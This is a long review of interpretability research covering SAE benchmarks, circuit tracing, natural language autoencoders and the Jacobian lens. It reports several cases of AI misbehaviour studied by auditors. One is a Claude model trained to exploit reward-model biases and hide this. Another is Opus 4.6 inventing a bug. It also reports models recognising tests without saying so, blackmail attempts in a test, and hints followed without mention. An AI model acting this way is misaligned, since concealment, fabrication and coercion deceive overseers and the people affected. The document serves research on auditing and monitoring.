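| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the labels on their latents. When Wu's team instead chose latents by testing them on labelled examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did about as well, though, so the test was not hard. Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than an SAE at steering.

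Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. All three worked at the Technion, and Mueller was also at Northeastern. Some latents mainly respond to the input, while others mainly affect the output. Steering with a latent that responded to the word "primary" had almost no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength made the model repeat "school". Steering with a latent for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers amplified each latent once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with that latent became more likely.

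When they kept only latents that passed a strict version of this check, the steering score in the larger Gemma model rose from AxBench's 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers. But their SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without filtering, so most of the gain at layer 31 came from some other difference in the experiment. The comparison also favours SAEs because the filter discards many latents, and a user who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent was discarded has none to use.

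A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), came from the Technical University of Denmark in May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by comparing their activations with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved on the new concepts and still scored higher than SAE steering, so some of the gain probably came from the concepts being simpler. The result supports the suspicion raised in the AxBench paper that bad labels had held SAEs back. It doesn't show that SAE steering would make a good product, and Jørgensen and Hansen call such steering "controlled damage" to the model.

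### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had failed a test that the team chose partly because SAEs might do well on it. The task was to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests hidden in kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. The team also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

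Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the new prompts when given only the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that some of the relevant information was lost in the reconstruction.

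The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, speculating that the field had over-invested in it, but kept SAEs as one tool among others. Its own experiment alone would not have changed its direction, but Kantamneni's group, AxBench and a 2024 study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy had reached similar conclusions. The 2024 study found that SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons.

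Outsiders reported the weakness first. Chaudhary and Geiger found in 2024 that SAE latents were worse than plain neurons at separating geographical facts in GPT-2 small, and AxBench followed in January 2025. But the outside work was not fully independent of the lab team. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote two of the critical papers, and both AxBench and Kantamneni's study relied on Gemma Scope. The lab team's most distinctive contribution was to change its plans publicly after investing heavily in the method.

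### Eight measures in one benchmark

SAEBench also appeared in March 2025. Its 15 authors included independent researchers and staff of Decode Research, University College London and Anthropic. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it uses the SAE's reconstruction |
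| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts when it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often latents for first letters miss words they should catch |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology but keeps other knowledge |
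| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |

The measures often gave conflicting results. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents together in nested dictionaries, were worse at reconstruction than several other designs, but at the usual levels of sparsity they scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

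SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. It acknowledges that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a high rank doesn't mean an SAE is the right tool.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). A random model has learned nothing, so a score that measures learned features should be low for its latents. The team had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 latents from each SAE and then use the descriptions to predict where the latents would fire. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents from the random and trained versions scored about the same. In the smallest models, the trained version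 scored higher, which fits the clear difference Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

A random network can have readable latents because it still gives each word a consistent starting vector. An SAE can learn a latent for "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" will predict well when it activates. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. They also found that latents in later layers respond to a wider range of words in trained models, but still respond to only one or a few in random models. The interpretability score does not capture this difference.

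Korznikov and colleagues, at HSE University and other institutions, used trained language models but made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder instead. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
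|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, but on reconstruction and RAVEL only the soft-frozen version does. That version is less random than it sounds, because its directions had plenty of room to learn. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but could still reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

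The strictly frozen versions are better null models, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL. The sparse probing result is the most troubling. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a dictionary of random directions contained one that detected a given concept as well as the best latent in a trained SAE.

### Auditing the benchmark

In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited the benchmark. The audit covered its measures of overall quality and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's study instead of five. It did not cover unlearning or absorption.

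SCR and TPP did badly. Five runs of TPP on the same SAE averaged 0.094 at one setting, but varied so much that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. At their largest setting, both measures fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the known features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP had almost no correlation with true SAE quality at its standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either measure.

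Sparse probing performed better. On artificial data, its scores generally agreed with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features, but they stopped distinguishing between good SAEs once nearly all of them scored above 99%. The sae-probes version was the most reliable measure overall, and a difference of 0.008 between two single runs was enough to be meaningful. RAVEL's combined score was also very repeatable, but Chanin could not check it on artificial data because it requires a real language model.

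Even the better measures were poor at detecting the small differences that SAE designers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and scored them on 34 metrics, counting different settings separately. Only seven metrics distinguished the variants with confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

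This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, though they also did well on absorption and RAVEL. Two other problems remain. Reconstruction is precise but can miss most of the true features, and a random decoder could match a trained one on the older version of sparse probing. The results in which prompting and linear probes beat SAEs still hold, because those comparisons didn't use SCR or TPP.

### Can SAEs find what nobody is looking for?

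Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that probing for a known concept doesn't test what SAEs are supposed to do. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not help a probe generalise. Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post noted that a linear probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly the right concept, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. The model's representation of harm might also differ slightly from the benchmark's definition, and an SAE that captured that representation accurately would then do worse on the benchmark.

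On this view, SAEs are for discovery. A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought of and labelled, while an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* thought the probing results were "not very important" to someone who wanted SAEs only for discovery, but had hoped SAEs would be useful more broadly.

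Some evidence suggests that SAEs are useful for finding flaws in datasets. SAE latents helped Smith and colleagues find accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from what the SAEs had revealed. Kantamneni's group found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts. The best latent for telling them apart responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

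CoLA is a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A sparse autoencoder latent that seemed to detect bad grammar disagreed with many of the labels, often correctly. A vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. The latent was much more accurate than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the probe had learned from the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones.

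But simpler methods could often have made the same discoveries. Ordinary probes also revealed the punctuation problem and the errors in CoLA. Marks acknowledged two similar cases from research with SAEs. In an auditing game, where investigators looked for a problem that others had trained into a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using SAEs. In the other, researchers used SAE latents to stop a classifier from judging people's professions by their gender, without labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

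One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding convincing uses for them should not be so hard. Marks agreed that some of these results counted against SAEs, but thought others counted against interpretability as a whole, because nobody needs to look inside a model if searching its training data is enough to find its flaw.

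## Results that needed a frontier lab's models or compute

Some of the best-known results in interpretability concern closed models such as Claude. A result like this may depend on up to four things that AI companies have and most other researchers lack:

- **Frontier weights**, if the experiment records or changes activations inside a particular closed model.
- **Large compute**, if the method involves training something big or running the model on billions of tokens.
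- **Training data and checkpoints**, if the question is where a behaviour came from or when it appeared.
- **A place in the release process**, if the researcher has to study a model before launch, while the company can still fix what the researcher finds.

Frontier models are much harder to get than compute, because a university with a large grant can rent GPUs but can't buy Claude's weights. The table lists what four projects found in specific models and whether someone could have reached the same results without a lab's models or without its compute. The methods themselves usually require fewer resources.

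| Project | Frontier weights | Large compute | Training data or checkpoints | Release process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (2024) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Natural language autoencoders (2026) | Yes | A moderate amount | To trace one fault to its source | For the audits |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | Yes | Very little | To compare stages of training | For the audits |

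### Sparse autoencoders on commercial models

By early 2024, researchers knew that SAEs could find readable latents in small language models, but only the developers of commercial models could test whether the method worked on those models too. In May 2024, Anthropic published SAEs with up to 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI followed in June with a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

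Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on frontier labs' models produced many readable latents, but about 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest SAE never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions of them, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Outsiders could not check the latents of either model, but they could repeat the method. OpenAI released its code and SAEs for GPT-2 small, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope that summer. Only the discovery that SAEs still work at that size required a frontier model.

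### Circuit tracing and a planned rhyme

In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presented ten case studies of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes its answers. In one of them, the model completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could begin the second line without any plan and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku did this. Their method has four steps:

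1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a kind of transcoder in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
2. They put the transcoder in place of Haiku's MLP layers. The result is called a replacement model.
3. For the prompt they wanted to explain, they copied the attention patterns from Haiku's own run and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output was wrong. The replacement model then gives exactly Haiku's output on this prompt.
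4. With the attention patterns fixed, a latent's direct effect on a later latent is its activation times a constant. They drew an arrow for each effect and deleted the weak ones, which left an attribution graph.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent for words that rhyme with "it" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a latent for "rabbit", so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If a latent for carrots contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes 0.8, the two latents account for 3.2 of the total 4.0, or 80%. The "replacement score" extends this idea to all the paths through a graph, measuring the share of the influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the input tokens rather than to error terms.

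In the real graph, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by changing Haiku's own activations. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green". This is strong evidence that Haiku had planned the rhyme.

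The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The ten case studies are therefore not typical of what someone would get from a new prompt.

### Repeating circuit tracing on small models

Anthropic helped the method spread quickly. On 29 May 2025, Decode Research and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a free library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). By August, users of Neuronpedia's browser version could also steer the models, as Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

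That month, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode compared their experience in the *Circuits Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues count three separate implementations besides the original: the public library, a second library from EleutherAI, and Goodfire's internal code. People had already made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

The replications confirmed that the method works on other models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B first activated latents for Texas and then latents for producing "Austin". It also had shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the explanation. In GPT-2, Goodfire studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some latents suited the task, such as one that responded to years ending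 in numbers near 11 and favoured larger numbers. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe problems with the method that are easier to see when several groups have used it:

- A graph explains one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds any two numbers.
- Transcoders can break up a structure that the model uses as a whole. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead showed something like a lookup table, with separate latents for different combinations of numbers.
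- In many graphs, error terms are so common that researchers can't follow the important paths.

The small models also had less interesting behaviour to explain. Larger open-weight models were available to download in 2025, so a lack of weights was not the main obstacle. Cross-layer transcoders are expensive, because a latent in the first layer needs a separate set of output weights for every layer of the model. A model with $n$ layers therefore needs

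$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

sets, which is 78 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and 3,240 for a model with 80 layers. An ordinary transcoder for each layer would need only 12 and 80. Storing the activations of a Llama model with a billion parameters takes more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens, though Lindsey and colleagues found ways to avoid storing them all at once. They also found that ordinary transcoders did worse than cross-layer ones, but not dramatically so, which gives outsiders a cheaper option.

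Outsiders have since added to the method. The research group OpenMOSS has built graphs that include attention, and the public library now supports transcoders trained at Meta, according to Neuronpedia (2026). This work shows that the method doesn't depend on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it doesn't let anyone outside Anthropic check the rhyme result in that model.

### Natural language autoencoders

Attribution graphs take a trained researcher a long time to read. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$. The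 second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer (AV) by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers measure success by the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstructions explain, which reached 0.6 to 0.8 for their NLAs.

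This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

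They returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, and found "rabbit" in the explanation of the activation at the line break. In that explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

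The main weakness of NLAs is that their explanations often contain false claims, which did not become rarer with training. One explanation of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was computing. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

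### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to work out why the model behaved so oddly.

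Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found the cause of the model's quirks 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped them find individual quirks, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the reason for them.

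This is a real improvement, but the agents with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on choosing the right layer, because NLAs trained on later layers described individual biases without mentioning reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. NLAs are therefore most useful when nobody knows which data to search, or when the data is unavailable. Outsiders are usually in that position, but here they would also need the model's weights.

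### A fault found before release

The clearest case that needed all of a developer's advantages came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model answered, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations named the language of the answer well in advance and hardly ever mentioned others.

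The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, which would have taught the model to detect subtle signs of a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found examples exactly like this. Finding what they had predicted is good evidence that these examples caused the fault, though retraining the model without them would test this directly.

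An outsider with the weights and an NLA could have made the same guess, but confirming it required the training data. The investigation was possible only because the team had access to an unfinished model that the public never used.

Anthropic also used the same audit methods to estimate how often Claude seems to recognise a test without mentioning it. It reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The comparison is more informative than the percentages because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer if the explanation of any one token mentioned a test. A grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of answers ($1 - 0.999^{50}$). Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this measurement on Claude.

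### What outsiders can do with NLAs

The idea itself did not need a frontier lab. Chalnev, an outside researcher, independently developed a very similar method at the same time. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar idea in 2023, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version while in the company's fellowship programme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and several trained NLAs for open-weight models. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. A well-equipped university lab could afford that. Using an NLA is slow, though, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so even Anthropic can't run one on everything a model does.

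Andy Xu trained an NLA for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found the NLA surprisingly good at simple concepts but could not get it to show planning in poetry. That could be a limitation of the NLA, or the small model may not plan its rhymes.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A much cheaper way to put activations into words came from outside the labs in 2020, when a blogger known as nostalgebraist described the logit lens on LessWrong. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the vector $h_\ell$ in an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the model had to answer immediately:

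$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens works well in late layers but often produces nonsense in early ones, because it depends on the model representing a concept the same way in every layer.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, removed this assumption. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in its activations affects the final vectors at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 pieces of text:

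$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\bigr)$$

A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian, so they named the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

To see what the correction does, imagine a stream with two dimensions. The unembedding reads "web" from the first and "spider" from the second, but an early layer stores "spider" in the first and "web" in the second. If the activation there is (3, 0.5), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" 0.5. A Jacobian that swaps the two dimensions turns the activation into (0.5, 3), so the J-lens correctly gives "spider" the higher score.

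Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one sentence and leaves the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. An older method, the tuned lens, also corrects each layer, but it learns to predict the model's final answer, so it tends to skip to that answer and miss the intermediate steps. The J-lens found these steps better than the tuned lens or the logit lens on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee's team tried, though the team still describes the logit lens as very useful in practice.

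### A workspace inside Claude

The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

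Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to work out the number of legs. It is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8" and so the swap changes the answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. In one test, they gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish text and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the text, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text. The model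 seems to use the workspace for flexible questions but not for routine work. The researchers take no position on whether this involves subjective experience, and they note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain.

Monitoring a model with the J-lens could also miss bad behaviour that has become routine, because it might never appear in the workspace. The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. It lists them without showing how they relate to one another, and some of the lists make no sense to anyone.

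Anthropic used the J-lens in its audit of Opus 4.6. In one test, the model failed to find a bug in some code and switched to inventing one. The J-lens showed "panic" at that switch and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

An experiment on an older blackmail test is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it usually remarked that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs with such remarks fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. Neel Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that the intervention may have only stopped the model from writing certain words, which would change how it continued. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

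### Replications on open-weight models

Fitting a J-lens takes one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream, repeated for each text. With 5,000 dimensions, the 1,000 texts that Anthropic used would take 5 million passes, while 25 texts would take 125,000. In Anthropic's own tests, as few as ten texts were enough to beat the older lenses. The method therefore needs far less compute than SAEs or NLAs.

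Outsiders took up the method almost immediately. *JLence* rebuilt it from its description and ran it on a Mac, using Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Others have shared their own lenses, including those for five models in *jspace lenses* and eight in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

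Being able to run the method is not the same as confirming the findings. Nanda and two researchers he supervised, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received an early draft from Anthropic and tried many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Recognising the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
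| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying other text | Moderate success |
| Answering questions in two steps | Unclear |
| Planning a rhyme | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Did not replicate |

The results on the two-step questions were unclear because swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. The sceptic's objection may therefore be right for Qwen on these questions, though it seems wrong for Claude. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. He thinks the failures could come from mistakes by his team or from Qwen being a weaker model.

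His team also found that when Qwen processes an ambiguous sentence, such as a pun or a line of poetry without context, the lens often shows Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Steering the model away from these tokens made it miss more puns. English vocabularies rarely have a single token for such an idea, so Anthropic's researchers would have had trouble seeing this in Claude. The result is preliminary, but it shows that an open-weight model can yield new findings that would be hard to get from a closed one.

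Nanda considers the J-lens about as useful as SAEs, good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them. A commenter on his review tested a public lens on a Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, while a simple method based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

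### Is the barrier falling?

Access to weights is becoming less of an obstacle, because researchers can now download very large models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking that Goodfire worked on. An open-weight model is often enough for studying how capable language models work in general, and Cammarata's audit of neurons didn't require a closed model. But researchers can't use an open-weight model to answer questions about a particular closed one. Studying Qwen, for example, won't show how often Claude recognises that it is being tested, because the two models were trained differently.

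Compute is still a barrier for some methods. A cross-layer transcoder for a model with almost 400 billion parameters would be a major project even for a company. But a J-lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model of that size, took Nanda's team about an hour on eight GPUs, using four pieces of text.

Outsiders also benefit when labs choose to release their code. Anthropic released code for circuit tracing two months after the original papers, and for both of its 2026 methods when it published them. It could have kept the methods private, as a competitor might.

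Training data is harder to obtain because few developers of open-weight models publish it. Olmo 3 is still an exception. Without the data, researchers can find a strange behaviour in a model and theorise about its origin, but they usually can't look for the training examples that produced it.

Outside evaluators can study a model before release only if its developer invites them. AI companies have given some, such as METR and Apollo Research, early access to some models, but how much this helps interpretability depends on the kind of access. Evaluators who can only send prompts could not have made an attribution graph or fitted a lens. Those who can also record activations could have noticed that Opus 4.6 was treating an English speaker as Russian, but they would still have had to ask the developer to search the training data.

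## Whether small teams have an advantage in a young field

Access to frontier models explains why some results came from inside AI companies. It doesn't explain why the circuits work began at one, because researchers elsewhere could also have studied InceptionV1. Another possible explanation is that small teams have an advantage while a field is young:

1. Before researchers agree on questions and methods, progress depends mostly on choosing what to study.
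2. A small group with a shared view can choose unusual questions more easily than a large one.
3. Once researchers have agreed on methods and shared their tools, many people can test and extend the work faster than a few.
4. Small teams therefore lead early and the wider field leads later, except where companies restrict access.

This argument is about team size, not who employs the teams. Three people at Conjecture wrote the 2022 report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while Anthropic's first transformer paper had 25 authors. Even if every premise is true, the argument can't explain why some of the early small teams worked at AI companies.

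### Did the field have a paradigm?

The first premise draws on Thomas Kuhn, a philosopher and historian of science who argued in 1962 that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards that they share. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, summarises Kuhn's terms. A field is pre-paradigmatic while its researchers have no agreed theory or body of facts. In normal science, they share a paradigm and use it to solve puzzles. Results that don't fit the paradigm gradually accumulate until the field enters a crisis, when researchers question its basic assumptions and may adopt a new paradigm.

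According to *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* (2024), Kuhn thought that researchers in a field that does not yet have a paradigm gather facts mostly at random. If they do choose what to study almost at random, a hundred groups should make more lucky choices than one. A small team has an advantage only if its members are better than other people at judging what will turn out to matter.

People often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic. Lee Sharkey, who worked on the Conjecture report, thinks it never was. In his view, it took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older approach that explains the mind using networks of simple units. He gives several parallels:

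| Interpretability | Neuroscience |
|---|---|
| Finding the inputs that most excite a neuron | Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on vision (1959) |
| Ablation | Burning or cooling part of a brain |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding |
| A "Donald Trump" neuron (2021) | A "Jennifer Aniston" neuron (2005) |

Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks had any understandable structure, so showing some was itself a contribution. Polysemantic neurons caused a crisis, and the second wave began in 2022 with research on superposition and then SAEs. By June 2025 he saw another crisis, because researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, larger dictionaries kept splitting latents that had seemed basic, and Google DeepMind had just published its negative results.

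He hopes that a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

Each part should be simple, and the network should need as few parts as possible on any one input. If $P_1$ stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, removing it should make no difference to a text about tax law. The parts have to add up to the original weights, so no mechanism can be missing. But a commenter pointed out that researchers could still get one large part that nobody can explain. Sharkey develops this method and used the essay to invite people to work on it at Goodfire, so he has a stake in the idea that the field needs a new wave, though he did say that the third wave hadn't arrived.

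Some of the parallels with neuroscience are weak. Another commenter, who had a background in neuroscience, objected that nearly every science turns things up or down to see what happens. A third asked what else to call a field without a remotely satisfactory paradigm. Sharkey accepts that the field could count as pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning, where its researchers had to fight for recognition, so the disagreement is partly about words. When the researcher Adam Shai asked what difference it made, Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure it affected what anyone should do. He thought that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

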